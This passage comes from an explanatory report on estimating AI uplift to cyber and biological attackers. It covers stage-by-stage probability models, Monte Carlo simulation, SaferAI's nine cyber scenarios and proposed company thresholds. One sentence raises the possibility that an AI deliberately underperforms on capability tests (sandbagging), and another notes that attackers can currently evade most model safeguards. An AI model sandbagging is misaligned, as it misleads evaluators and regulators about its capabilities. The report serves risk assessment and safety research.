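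If AI helps with the earlier stages but a hard final stage remains, we would expect trials to show gains on the parts and no visible effect on the whole. Suppose AI raises the share of people who reach the last stage from 30 to 45 per cent, and 10 per cent of them pass it with or without AI. The probability of completing the pathway then rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent. A trial needs about 160 people per group to detect the gain in reaching the last stage, but about 2,500 to detect the gain in completing the pathway. With 75 people per group, we would expect only two or three in each group to complete it.

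The same pattern would appear if the help were no use to an attacker. The additional people who reach the last stage may be the ones who can't pass it, in which case their progress would not increase the number who finish. On the task where the groups differed most, chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner on average. A longer trial might settle the question by showing whether participants who had not succeeded were stuck or just needed more time.

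Participants with chatbots were also more likely to begin the tasks. Outside a trial, that could mean more people attempt the pathway. This effect would change the number of actors or attempts in the risk equation, and a trial that recruits a fixed number of people can't measure it.

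## Combining stage estimates into an overall figure

Elicitation and trials give an analyst a range for every stage, but the chain rule multiplies single numbers. Murray and colleagues use Monte Carlo simulation to combine the ranges.

### From ranges to a distribution

The first step is to turn each expert's answers into a curve that shows how plausible the expert finds each value. For probabilities, Murray and colleagues use the beta distribution, a family of curves that stay between 0 and 1 and can be skewed in either direction. For counts and dollar amounts, which have no natural ceiling, they use the related PERT distribution, whose average is given by the weighted formula from the section on expert judgment.

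Suppose an expert's best guess for a stage is 0.2, and they are 90 per cent confident that the true value lies between 0.06 and 0.58. A beta distribution fits those answers almost exactly. It peaks at 0.2, but its average is 0.29 because the range extends further above 0.2 than below it.

The simulation then repeats four steps many times:

1. Pick one expert at random, with an equal chance for each.
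2. Draw one value from each of that expert's curves.
3. Multiply the stage values to get the chance that an attempt succeeds, then multiply by the values for attackers, attempts and harm to get a yearly loss.
4. Record the result.

The recorded losses form a distribution whose average is the expected yearly loss. The analyst can also count how many draws exceed a limit such as $1 billion.

All the values in one round come from the same expert because an expert's opinions about different stages tend to go together. Someone who thinks AI is of little use to attackers will usually give low figures throughout. Here are two hypothetical experts' estimates for the four-stage example, with AI help:

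| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.137 |
| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.027 |
| Average for each stage | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.066 |

The two experts' own totals average 0.082, while the product of the stage averages is 0.066. A simulation that picked an expert at random for each stage would also average 0.066. Only one round in eight would use the same expert throughout, and the rest would mix the two, which would hide most of their fivefold disagreement. The simulation instead uses one expert per round, which preserves the disagreement. It still draws each stage separately from that expert's curves, so it assumes that an expert who guessed too low at one stage is no more likely to have guessed too low at the next.

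The product of the best guesses has no clear meaning, though it is simpler to calculate. If an expert gives the range above (best guess 0.2, average 0.29) for each of four stages, the product of the best guesses is 0.0016. The average of the simulated totals is 0.0067, and their median, the value that half the draws exceed, is about 0.0034, because the small gap at each stage compounds over four. With best guesses of 0.8 and ranges that stretch equally far downward, the product of the best guesses is 0.41 and the true average is 0.26. Multiplying best guesses therefore tends to understate the chance of success on pathways with unlikely stages and overstate it on pathways with easy ones.

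### Nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies this calculation to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. It compares the baseline with help from the best AI of October 2025 and with help from a hypothetical model that reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks the paper uses.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected yearly loss was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI. Expected losses rose again with the model that saturated the benchmarks. Amateur phishing had the largest relative increase at the 2025 level, but otherwise there was no clear link between an attacker's skill and the uplift. In explaining their estimates, the simulated experts often cited a narrow obstacle that AI could not yet overcome. For attacks on large infrastructure, they judged that current AI gave no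 meaningful help with the most sophisticated work, but that a model that saturated the benchmarks probably would.

The scenarios also differed in how the risk rose. In the data-theft scenario, attackers succeeded no more often per attempt, but there were many more attacks. SaferAI had paired some scenarios to see whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger victims. For ransomware it found no clear sign of this, since the number of attackers rose for small companies but barely changed for large ones.

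In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI help appeared to reduce the risk. SaferAI traces this partly to the distortion described earlier, in which the simulated experts' narrow ranges pull down the average of a lopsided factor. The simulated experts also expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers slightly. Because the factors are multiplied together, cutting each of four by 10 per cent lowers the total by 34 per cent. All four factors fell in the espionage scenario.

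These falls are therefore weak evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The same distortion lowered individual factors in three scenarios where the total rose, so those increases may be too small. The published error bars don't show the problem because they cover only the middle half of the draws with AI help, divided by the average baseline. This leaves out the baseline's own uncertainty and the highest quarter of the results.

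SaferAI advises against using the exact numbers for decisions but thinks they can still be useful for relative comparisons, such as which risk to tackle first. Even these comparisons need care, because in two of the nine scenarios the direction of the change may be an artefact. Eight of the nine rely on simulated experts, whose total was well below that of the human experts in the one scenario both groups estimated. The "late 2025" results are also out of date. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues put the best score on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, at about 93 per cent and ruled the benchmark out as a risk indicator because it was saturated.

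### Attributing the increase to stages

A single total doesn't show which stages account for the increase, so SaferAI divides the increase among the factors using *Shapley values*, a method from game theory for sharing out a joint result. The method applies the changes one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each factor with its average effect. With plain probabilities the order matters, because a gain at stage 2 adds more once stage 1 has improved. SaferAI therefore works in logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each factor's contribution is then the logarithm of the ratio of its new value to its old one, whatever the order.

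In the four-stage example, the logarithms of the ratios 1.2, 2, 1.25 and 1.1 are 0.18, 0.69, 0.22 and 0.10. They add up to 1.19, the logarithm of the overall ratio of 3.3. The table compares the resulting shares with two simpler measures in plain probabilities. The true increase in the overall probability is 0.046, from 0.02 to 0.066.

| | Share of the increase, in logarithms | Rise if AI helps only at this stage | Fall if AI stops helping only at this stage |
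|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 15% | 0.004 | 0.011 |
| Stage 2 | 58% | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| Stage 3 | 19% | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Stage 4 | 8% | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Sum | 100% | 0.031 | 0.063 |

The logarithmic shares suit a decision-maker who wants to know where a model's help matters most, because they add up to the total and don't depend on the order of the changes. The middle column suits someone assessing a narrow tool that helps at one stage while attackers do the rest unaided. That column sums to less than 0.046 because it leaves out the compounding between stages.

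The last column is useful for choosing a safeguard. Removing AI help at stage 2 prevents 0.033 of the 0.046 increase, or 72 per cent, although the stage's logarithmic share is only 58 per cent. The figures in this column can't be added either, because the effect of compounding is included in more than one of them. Two safeguards that would each prevent a large part of the increase may together prevent much less than the sum of their separate effects.

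The shares also don't measure the size of the increase. SaferAI scales them so that their absolute values add up to 100 per cent. If AI help raised one factor by 1 per cent and left the others unchanged, that factor's share would be 100 per cent, the same as if it had risen tenfold. A reader comparing two scenarios needs the overall ratios as well.

Across SaferAI's scenarios, none of the four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and harm) was consistently the main driver. Attempts per attacker were never the largest, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure. Results for the stages within the chance of success were just as mixed, with one type of stage among the most important in many scenarios but having a negative share in others. A defender could not safely apply one scenario's priorities to another.

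### Which estimate drives the uncertainty

*Sensitivity analysis* shows which input adds most to the uncertainty in the total. AI may hardly affect that input. Suppose the experts in the four-stage example put the probability of success with AI help between 0.35 and 0.45 at stage 2, and between 0.15 and 0.95 at stage 4. Varying stage 2 over its range moves the pathway probability only from 0.058 to 0.074, while varying stage 4 moves it from 0.018 to 0.114. A new trial would therefore narrow the range of the total most if it tested stage 4, even though that stage accounts for only 8 per cent of the uplift.

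The choice would be different if the analyst cared only about the uplift ratio. If stage 4 is uncertain because nobody knows how hard it is, that uncertainty affects both the baseline and the AI-assisted figure, and largely cancels out in the ratio. A regulator with a limit on expected harm needs a better estimate of stage 4, but a developer who wants to know how much its model changes the risk may not.

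SaferAI measures sensitivity with Borgonovo's delta index, which is the average difference between the distribution of the total and the distribution that would remain if one factor's true value were known. All four factors contributed about equally, and none explained the spread on its own, which suggests that no single study would narrow the results much.

The human experts disagreed most about the quantities, which Murray and colleagues had expected to deserve attention first. The even split may be partly due to the simulated experts' narrower ranges.

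An analysis like this covers only the uncertainties included in the calculation. SaferAI's calculation takes the AI's benchmark score as given, but that score may be too low because evaluators failed to draw out everything the AI can do or because the AI deliberately underperformed (sandbagging). Every estimate based on the score would then be too low at once. Murray and colleagues expect that this uncertainty would outweigh every other parameter if they included it.

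### Rare, very large losses

Murray and colleagues run a single Monte Carlo loop, in which all the randomness represents uncertainty about the true averages and none represents luck. The spread of their results therefore doesn't show how much outcomes vary from year to year. For example, if attackers make ten attempts a year, each with a 0.066 probability of success, the loop records the average of 0.66 successes a year but not the fact that about half of all years will have none.

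If 90 per cent of draws exceed $1 billion, the analyst can be 90 per cent confident, given the model, that the *expected* yearly loss exceeds $1 billion. This doesn't mean that losses will exceed $1 billion in nine years out of ten. A second, inner loop could simulate losses in individual years, which Murray and colleagues list as a possible extension.

The elicitation format makes extreme losses even harder to capture. Suppose 99 in 100 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the hundredth costs $1 billion. The average is about $11 million, but an expert thinking of typical cases might answer $1 million, with a range from $0.5 million to $3 million. The PERT curve fitted to that answer ends somewhere above $3 million but far below $1 billion, so sampling from it can never produce the billion-dollar case, and the total comes out roughly ten times too low. The expert may not learn of the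 error from past incidents, because a record of 50 such attacks has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the expensive ones.

SaferAI acknowledges that its totals probably understate the risk where losses are distributed this way, and says this is most likely for harm per attack. It recommends modelling the extremes separately. It adds that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount to an expected value. That preference is reasonable when a law applies to single catastrophes. A thousand losses of $1 million and one loss of $1 billion have the same total, but only the single large loss could meet the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53.

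### A common threshold for AI companies

Anterola and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a different purpose in their July 2026 paper. They want a minimum threshold that all AI companies could share, and they use expected harm as the common unit for comparing the companies' different rules. For each pathway, they apply the chain rule to the phases of the attack, leaving out any phase that the pathway doesn't need. For cyberattacks, they then estimate the harm that AI adds:

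added harm = extra attacks as a share of the baseline × baseline attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success

Most of the inputs are the paper's own assumptions. It divides an estimated $500 billion of yearly cyber harm among ten pathways and sets the numbers to add up to that total, so the pathways are not ten independent pieces of evidence, as the paper acknowledges. For ransomware against large organisations, it assumes 50,000 baseline attacks a year, 10 per cent more with AI, a 0.6 chance of success for each additional attack and $4 million in harm per success. This gives 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion of additional harm a year. Across all ten pathways, the additional harm comes to $67.9 billion a year for a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, if anyone can use it through a public API.

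The $12 billion includes only harm from the additional attacks. If the success rate of the 50,000 existing attacks also rose from the paper's baseline of 0.5 to 0.6, the added harm on that pathway would be $32 billion.

The 0.6 comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, not from multiplying phase probabilities. That result is compatible with a true rate from about 0.26 to 0.88. Anterola and colleagues also take phase probabilities for the same kind of attack from SaferAI's ransomware model. Multiplying these gives 0.084, a seventh of the test result, which would cut the $12 billion to $1.7 billion. They call the discrepancy an open modelling question and leave 0.084 out of the harm total.

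About 73 per cent of the total comes from high-volume crime by the two least skilled groups of attackers and doesn't depend on the test, so a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion. The paper also sets the benefits of AI for defenders to zero, although it judges that defensive AI is most mature against this kind of crime. Offsetting three-quarters of the harm from those two groups would lower the total to $30.7 billion.

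Anterola and colleagues don't run a Monte Carlo simulation, so these are single values without ranges. They do vary the baseline. The added harm is $13.6 billion if yearly cyber harm without AI is $100 billion, and $135.8 billion if it is $1 trillion. Both figures are far above the $1 billion reference point, and the researchers make strong claims only about this result for public access.

The result is robust largely because the reference point is only 0.2 per cent of the $500 billion baseline. The estimate would fall below it if the increase in the number of attacks were about 68 times smaller than assumed, for example 0.3 per cent more phishing instead of 20 per cent. To achieve the same reduction, safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of the public level, which the paper proposes as a target for auditors to check. The paper also proposes adding safeguards when a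 model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, with the computing budget fixed in advance. This trigger doesn't rely on the dollar figures.

For biological attacks, the paper keeps the formula but gives no number. In cybersecurity, breach reports and test results can correct a wrong estimate. Sophisticated biological attacks have a modern base rate of effectively zero, so nobody can observe the number of attempts, the chance of completing the pathway or the harm per success. Experts can refine their estimates of each stage but have no record of outcomes to check them against. Anterola and colleagues also found no single test that covers the whole pathway, still distinguishes between the strongest models and has been validated outside one company. No one has published stage-by-stage estimates for the full pathway that start from an explicit baseline and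 that the companies accept.

Once such estimates exist, one proposed threshold would apply when the 90th percentile of the simulated uplift ratios exceeds a preset limit, such as 2, provided that the uplift comes from the stages that hold the whole pathway back. Under this rule, greater uncertainty makes the threshold easier to cross. A panel with a median ratio of 1.3 and a 90 per cent range of 0.7 to 2.4 would cross it, while a panel with the same median and a range of 1.0 to 1.7 would not. The rule treats uncertainty about a catastrophe cautiously, but it also gives a company that wants to avoid extra safeguards a reason to prefer experts who give narrow ranges.

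## Dependence between stages and double counting

The simulation in the previous section multiplies one value per stage. By the chain rule, the product is exact if each value is conditional on success at all earlier stages. If the values are instead success rates for attackers in general, the product is correct only if passing one stage doesn't change the chances at the next. It usually does, because the skill, money or AI help that gets attackers through one stage usually helps at the others too. Analysts call this *dependence*, meaning that success or quality of work at one stage changes the chances at another.

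### Multiplying averages

The error from multiplying the results of fresh-start trials, shown earlier for two stages, can be much larger with three. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each stage with a probability of 0.9, while the other nine pass each stage with a probability of 0.1. The average success rate at any single stage is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18, and an analyst who multiplies three such averages gets 0.0058. The true figure is the average of the two groups' chances of completing the pathway, 0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0738, which is almost 13 times as high. Multiplying the averages gives too low a figure because each average includes the many unskilled attackers, while nearly everyone who completes the pathway is skilled.

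Suppose that AI help raises the less skilled attackers' chance to 0.3 at every stage and does nothing for the skilled ones. The average chance at each stage doubles to 0.36, so the product of the averages rises eightfold, to 0.0467. The true probability rises only from 0.0738 to 0.0972, a factor of about 1.3.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Stage 2, given success at stage 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
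| Stage 3, given success at stages 1 and 2 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| True pathway probability | 0.0738 | 0.0972 | 1.3 |
| Product of the stage averages | 0.0058 | 0.0467 | 8 |

Multiplying averages therefore understates the level of risk and, in this case, greatly overstates the uplift. It always understates the level when the same attackers have the advantage at every stage, but the error in the uplift depends on whom the AI helps. If the AI raised the skilled attackers' chance at each stage from 0.9 to 1 and left the others at 0.1, the product of the averages would rise by a factor of 1.18 and the true probability by a factor of 1.37, so multiplying averages would understate the uplift too.

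The size of the error depends on how much the attackers differ. If half of them pass each of three stages with a probability of 0.6 and half with 0.4, the product of the averages is 0.125, while the true probability of passing all three is 0.14. That difference is small compared with the other uncertainties. Scenarios should be defined as narrowly as Murray and colleagues define them, because this makes the attackers in each one more alike. Some dependence between stages will remain, since attackers at the same level still differ in persistence and resources, and a poorly defended victim is an easier target at every stage.

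### Conditioning on the previous stage

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI asks experts to estimate the chance of passing each stage given success at the *previous* stage, without mentioning any earlier ones. This approach falls between the two rows of figures above. The paper argues that it gives the same overall probability as conditioning on all earlier stages. Every stage in its models is required, so an attack that has failed at any stage cannot succeed overall, and the experts need not consider it.

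Conditioning only on the previous stage is equivalent to conditioning on all earlier stages if nobody can pass a stage without having passed all the earlier ones. "Passed stage 2" then means the same as "passed stages 1 and 2". The equivalence can break down even when every stage is required, because an attacker might work on two stages in parallel, fail the first and pass the second. The attack fails, but the attacker still counts as having passed stage 2. In the two-group example, if everyone tried every stage, the chance of passing stage 3 would be 0.5 among those who passed stage 2, and 0.82 among those who passed both earlier stages. Conditioning only on the previous stage then gives 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.045. That is much closer to the correct 0.0738 than the product of the averages is, but still about 40 per cent too low. The uplift ratio is 1.6 instead of 1.3.

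SaferAI notes that its stages need not happen in the order the model lists them, and that one attack may include the same stage several times. The accuracy of the result therefore depends on what the experts imagine when they make their estimates. An expert who pictures an attack that has gone well so far will give the right kind of estimate even if the question mentions only the previous stage, while one who pictures any attacker capable of the previous stage will give a lower estimate.

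The wording of a question can lead experts to estimate the wrong probability. In their published prompt for simulated experts, Murray and colleagues explain that the chance of success varies with the attacker's skill and the target's defences, and ask for "the mean success probability across all these varied attempts". A literal reader would answer 0.18 for every stage of the two-group example. The analysts intend their estimates to be conditional on success at earlier stages, but the prompt's fixed wording doesn't include this condition, although they could add it in the blank for each stage's assumptions.

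SaferAI's second reason for thinking that its estimates allow for dependence is that the experts also condition them on a benchmark score. This removes one cause that the stages share. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI model's capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that helps a lot at one stage probably helps a lot at others. Once the analyst fixes the model's score, its capability no longer varies between attempts and can't link the stages, but differences in the attackers' skill and the victims' defences can still link them.

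Anterola and colleagues define their phase probabilities as fully conditional, yet they list ignoring correlation between stages among their simplifications. These statements are hard to reconcile, because fully conditional probabilities already include the correlation. The numbers may not quite match the definition, since the phase values for the ransomware pathway come from SaferAI's estimates, for which experts conditioned only on the previous stage. If so, their product of 0.084 is probably too low, which could explain part of the gap between it and the 0.6 measured in the simulated attack.

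An analyst with correct conditional probabilities can still mispredict the effect of a safeguard. SaferAI warns that its network can't be used to answer questions such as how likely success at one stage is given success at another. Suppose a developer blocks AI help at stage 1 of the two-group example but not at the later stages. An analyst who changes the stage 1 probability from 0.36 back to 0.18 and leaves the others at 0.45 and 0.60 gets 0.0486, half of the original 0.0972. But the safeguard also keeps many of the weaker attackers from reaching stages 2 and 3, so the probabilities there rise to 0.60 and 0.75. The true result is 0.081, which is only a sixth lower than the original. The calculation in the first section, in which removing the model's help at stage 2 halved the chance of success, assumed that the later probabilities would stay the same.

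### Access as a shared cause

Access to a model links the stages in the same way as skill, because an attacker who gets around the safeguards can often use the model throughout the attack. In the four-stage example, the pathway probability is 0.02 without help and 0.066 with it. If half of the attackers have access, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.066 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.043. An analyst who instead averages the probabilities at each stage gets 0.55, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525, whose product is 0.039.

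When only some attackers have access to AI, multiplying the average probabilities for each stage understates both the pathway probability and the uplift, because the same attackers gain at every stage. The gap is small in a short pathway with modest uplift, but it grows with the number of stages. Suppose ten stages each have a success probability of 0.5 without AI and 0.75 with it, and half of the attackers have access. The true pathway probability is 0.029, but multiplying the stage averages gives 0.009, less than a third of that.

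Averaging by stage would be correct if the model refused half of all requests at each stage at random, regardless of what had happened before. In the ten-stage pathway, this would leave attackers with the 0.009 chance of success. Shutting out half of the attackers and letting the other half use the model freely would also withhold half of the help, but would leave attackers with the higher average chance of 0.029. Real refusals are unlikely to be so independent, since an attacker who gets past one has probably learned something about getting past the next.

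SaferAI left access out of its cyber models because determined attackers can currently get round most safeguards. It suggests adding a single multiplier for access once safeguards improve. This multiplier handles the dependence correctly if it applies only to the added risk, as in the first section. The calculation is again 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.046 = 0.043. Asking experts to allow for refusals at every stage would bring the error back.

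### Counting the same thing twice

An analyst who ignores dependence overlooks a link between stages. *Double counting* is the opposite mistake of including the same AI benefit, or the same cause of failure, more than once in the model.

In the four-stage example, AI help doubles the stage 2 probability and multiplies the stage 3 probability by 1.25. Suppose the help works by preventing a flaw that would have ended the attempt at stage 2. An expert might then raise the stage 3 estimate from 0.4 to 0.5 because fewer attempts contain the flaw. This counts the flaw twice, as the analyst did with faulty products, because attempts with the flaw never reached stage 3. Keeping the stage 3 estimate at 0.4 lowers the uplift for the whole pathway from 3.3 to 2.64.

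The same help from AI can raise the probability of success at two stages without double counting. This happens when AI helps some attackers pass stage 2 and also improves the work of those who would have passed anyway, if better work makes stage 3 easier. To tell this apart from double counting, an organiser can ask the stage 3 expert whether an attempt that reached stage 3 without AI would still have had the problem that AI solves.

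A cause of failure is easiest to count twice when it can occur at any stage, as detection by the victim can. Suppose incident records show that attackers pass each of three stages half the time, so the pathway probability is 0.125. Those records already include attempts that failed because the victim noticed, so an analyst who adds a fourth stage for avoiding detection, with a probability of 0.6, counts detection twice and gets 0.075. If AI raises the chance of avoiding detection throughout the attack from 0.6 to 0.8, the true pathway probability rises by a third, to 0.167. If the analyst raises both the original three stages and the detection stage to reflect this, the estimate rises by 78 per cent. In some of its models, SaferAI avoided this problem by leaving out the stage for evading defences, or setting it to 100 per cent, where the other estimates already covered it.

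The same gain can also be counted twice, in the number of attempts and in the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 100 groups start preparing an attack each year, 20 finish preparing and launch one, and half of those succeed. AI help lets 40 groups finish preparing, so successes double from 10 to 20. An analyst who doubles both the number of attempts and the probability of a preparation stage will report a fourfold uplift. Under SaferAI's rule, when an attack can't begin without some preparation, failing at the preparation lowers the number of attempts, and that stage gets a probability of 100 per cent.

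When AI speeds up work, it is harder to decide whether to count the gain as more attempts or as a higher success rate. Suppose an attacker has time for three tries at a stage, each with an independent 0.2 chance of success. The chance of passing is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49. If AI makes each try twice as fast, the attacker has time for six, and the chance rises to 0.74, a ratio of 1.5. An analyst who treats every try as a separate attempt would find twice as many attempts and an unchanged success rate, which gives a ratio of 2. The ratio of 1.5 is right if the attacker stops after one success, and the ratio of 2 is right if every success does further harm. Counting the gain in both places gives a ratio of 3, which is too high in either case. The ratio of 1.5 also assumes that the tries are independent. An attacker who fails three times may lack the ability, in which case three more tries add little.

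Anterola and colleagues include both kinds of gain for the three least skilled of their five attacker tiers, and they acknowledge that their model is therefore not cautious in every respect. On the ransomware pathway from the previous section, raising the success rate from 0.5 to 0.6 accounts for $2 billion of the $12 billion in added harm. Including both gains is double counting only if they have the same cause, such as automation that speeds up the attackers and gives them more tries.

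### Interactions missing from the chain

A chain of pass-or-fail stages can also miss some effects. For example, attackers may always complete the preparation stage but do it well or badly. Its success probability then stays at 100 per cent, and any uplift from better preparation has to be included in the estimates for later stages, as in the earlier example of strong and weak results. SaferAI relies on the experts to include it there, but they may not, particularly if the benchmark that the organisers attached to a later stage tests a different skill from the one that preparation requires.

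Preparation often serves many attacks at once. SaferAI distinguishes a *campaign*, in which an attacker approaches hundreds or thousands of targets, from an attack on one of them. It sets the campaign-wide stages to 100 per cent so that the rest of the model can describe single attacks. This can give the right average number of successes but miss how they cluster in well-prepared campaigns. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 targets. One campaign in ten is well prepared and succeeds against 5 per cent of its targets, while the others succeed against 0.1 per cent. The average is 5.9 victims per campaign. If every attack succeeded independently at the average rate, 99.7 per cent of campaigns would have at least one victim. Only about 67 per cent do, and the well-prepared tenth average 50 victims each. A regulator whose threshold applies to a single large event needs that last figure.

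Partial success causes a similar problem. An attacker might pass a stage but leave traces that make later detection more likely, or that raise the victim's recovery costs. A model with only two outcomes per stage records this as an ordinary success. Experts may also disagree about what counts as passing. The reviewer in Murray and colleagues' falsification test remarked that an attacker who gets about 60 per cent of the data they were after often has enough for extortion. An expert who uses that standard will give a higher probability than one who assumes the attacker needs everything, even if both expect attackers to get the same amount of data.

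Some stages occur several times in the same attack. SaferAI asks for one probability that covers every occurrence, so the expert has to guess how many there are and whether the first success makes the others easier. If a stage occurs three times and the attacker has a 0.8 chance of success each time, the probability of getting through all three is 0.51. If the first success raises the chance to 0.95 for each later occurrence, that probability is 0.72. SaferAI concedes that such questions are hard to answer and may lower the quality of the estimates. It accepted this drawback to keep the number of stages to at most 14.

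The chance of success is also linked to other factors in the risk equation. A method that works more often wastes less of an attacker's effort and becomes more profitable, which may attract new attackers. Murray and colleagues tell experts to consider whether AI would draw in less skilled people, so the estimated number of attackers already includes this effect on average. However, their simulation leaves out the tendency of the number of attackers and the success rate to be high or low together. Suppose a success rate of 0.02 with 10 attackers is as likely as a success rate of 0.10 with 30 attackers, and each attacker tries once a year. The expected number of successes per year is the average of 0.2 and 3, or 1.6. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average success rate gives 20 × 0.06, or 1.2. Drawing every factor from the same expert's answers preserves some of this link,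 but it still treats each expert's uncertainty about the two factors as independent.

An AI model might help an attacker choose an approach or recover from a setback without improving their performance at any particular stage. SaferAI expects such help with planning to affect how many people can carry out an attack and how often they try. It says that one of its two benchmarks requires some planning, and leaves better tests of planning to future work. If no expert is responsible for planning, the risk model omits this uplift. If each expert allows for it separately, the errors multiply across stages. For example, raising the chance of success by 10 per cent at each of ten stages makes the whole pathway 2.6 times as likely to succeed.

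### Modelling the links

The easiest remedy is for organisers to ask experts how many of 1,000 attempts would pass stage 1, how many of those would go on to pass stage 2, and so on. This requires no more estimates than before, but the experts have to think about who is left at each stage, with and without AI help.

The organisers also have to accept answers that look wrong. SaferAI holds that an estimate should never fall when the hypothetical AI model becomes more capable, but a correct stage probability can fall, as the gated trial example showed. If an organiser mistakenly reset both later probabilities in the two-group example to their values without AI, the pathway uplift would be 2 instead of 1.3.

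A *common parent node* is a variable added to the Bayesian network to represent the shared cause, such as attacker skill. The analyst estimates how common each skill level is and obtains a probability for every stage at each level. If skill is the only thing linking the stages, multiplying the stage probabilities within a level gives an accurate result. The true figures in the two-group example were calculated this way. A parent node also predicts the effect of a safeguard correctly, because the mix of attackers at each later stage adjusts automatically. However, each additional level requires another complete set of stage estimates. Murray and colleagues describe this technique but decided against it for their cyber models to keep them simple.

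*Copulas* are another way to link events without specifying a cause. In a simulation, the analyst can draw a random number between 0 and 1 for each stage and let the attempt pass the stage if the number is below that stage's probability. Normally the numbers are unrelated. A copula makes them tend to be high or low together, while each stage's own success rate stays the same. Copulas therefore suit results from fresh-start trials, which measure each stage's success rate over everyone who took part.

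Copulas can also represent correlation between an expert's errors at different stages. The previous section simulated an expert who gave the same range at each of four stages, and the average was 0.0067 when the errors were treated as independent. But if the expert has misjudged the attackers' general ability, the four estimates will be all too high or all too low. Drawing all four values from the same point in the range raises the average to 0.024, more than three times as high, without any change in the expert's answers.

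To use a copula, the analyst needs to know how strongly each pair of parameters is correlated. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten. Hardly any evidence exists on these correlations in attacks. According to the workshop paper, the usual assumption of independence is rarely justified, but the added parameters may be so uncertain that including them defeats the purpose.

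Human reliability analysis, the study of how often operators make mistakes, offers a coarser method. The nuclear industry's Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP) has five *dependence levels* for neighbouring tasks. The analyst picks a level by judgment, and the formula for that level converts a task's overall success rate *p* into its success rate when the previous task succeeded. The table applies the formulas to the two-group example, where *p* is 0.18.

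| Dependence level | Chance of passing after success at the previous stage | With p = 0.18 | Probability of passing all three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.18 | 0.006 |
| Low | (1 + 19p) / 20 | 0.22 | 0.009 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p) / 7 | 0.30 | 0.016 |
| High | (1 + p) / 2 | 0.59 | 0.063 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

High dependence gives a probability reasonably close to the true 0.074, but the uplift is harder to get right. If the analyst still assumes high dependence when AI help raises *p* to 0.36, the pathway probability becomes 0.167 and the uplift 2.7, twice the true value. The AI help has made the two groups more alike, so the stages depend on each other less than before. Moderate dependence gives a probability of 0.073 and an uplift of 1.2. The analyst therefore has to choose the level separately for attackers with and without AI help, and the choice between two neighbouring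 levels can more than double the estimated uplift.

The next table shows how many numbers an expert would have to supply for ten stages at one level of AI capability.

| Approach | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| One probability per stage, stating the earlier success | 10 |
| Dependence levels between neighbouring stages | 19 |
| A parent node with two groups of attackers | 21 |
| A parent node for skill and another for access, each with two levels | 43 |
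| A copula with a correlation for every pair of stages | 55 |

SaferAI's human experts each gave 200 figures per round for ten factors, which already took weeks or months. On the same basis, using the parent node with two groups would require up to 420 figures per expert per round.

Before doing any of this, an analyst who has general success rates for each stage can check whether dependence could change the decision. However the stages are linked, the pathway probability can't exceed the lowest stage success rate, and if the links are all positive, it can't fall below the product of the rates. With AI help in the two-group example, those limits are 0.36 and 0.047. If a developer had to add safeguards when the probability exceeded 0.4, both limits would be below the threshold and the analyst could stop there. If the threshold were 0.1, it would fall between the limits, and the analyst would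 need a model of the links to find that the true figure, 0.097, is just below it.

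## How the choice of stages changes the answer

The methods in the previous section start from a fixed list of stages, which the analyst chooses. An analyst who divides the same pathway into more stages asks experts for more estimates and multiplies more of them together.

Suppose experts tend to say that AI gives "a little help" at every stage, and they express this as a ratio of 1.2. A model with five stages gives an uplift of 1.2⁵, or about 2.5. A model of the same attack that splits each stage in two gives 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, although nothing about the attackers or the AI has changed. Experts who allowed for the finer division would answer about 1.095 at each of the ten stages, because two such ratios multiply to 1.2.

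The same habit can affect the baseline. The table shows the results if experts give the same answers, 0.6 without AI and 0.72 with it, however many stages there are.

| Number of stages | Pathway probability without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.373 | 1.7 | 0.157 |
| 5 | 0.078 | 0.193 | 2.5 | 0.116 |
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.037 | 6.2 | 0.031 |
| 14 | 0.0008 | 0.010 | 12.8 | 0.009 |

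Each added stage lowers the estimated probability of a successful attack and raises the ratio, while the difference shrinks. With a threshold at a ratio of 2, the AI would be acceptable in the three-stage model and unacceptable in the five-stage one. Real experts don't make estimates this mechanically, and nobody appears to have measured how strongly their estimates of AI uplift depend on the number of stages. However, psychologists have measured how other ways of dividing a problem affect people's judgment.

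### Missing branches and split branches

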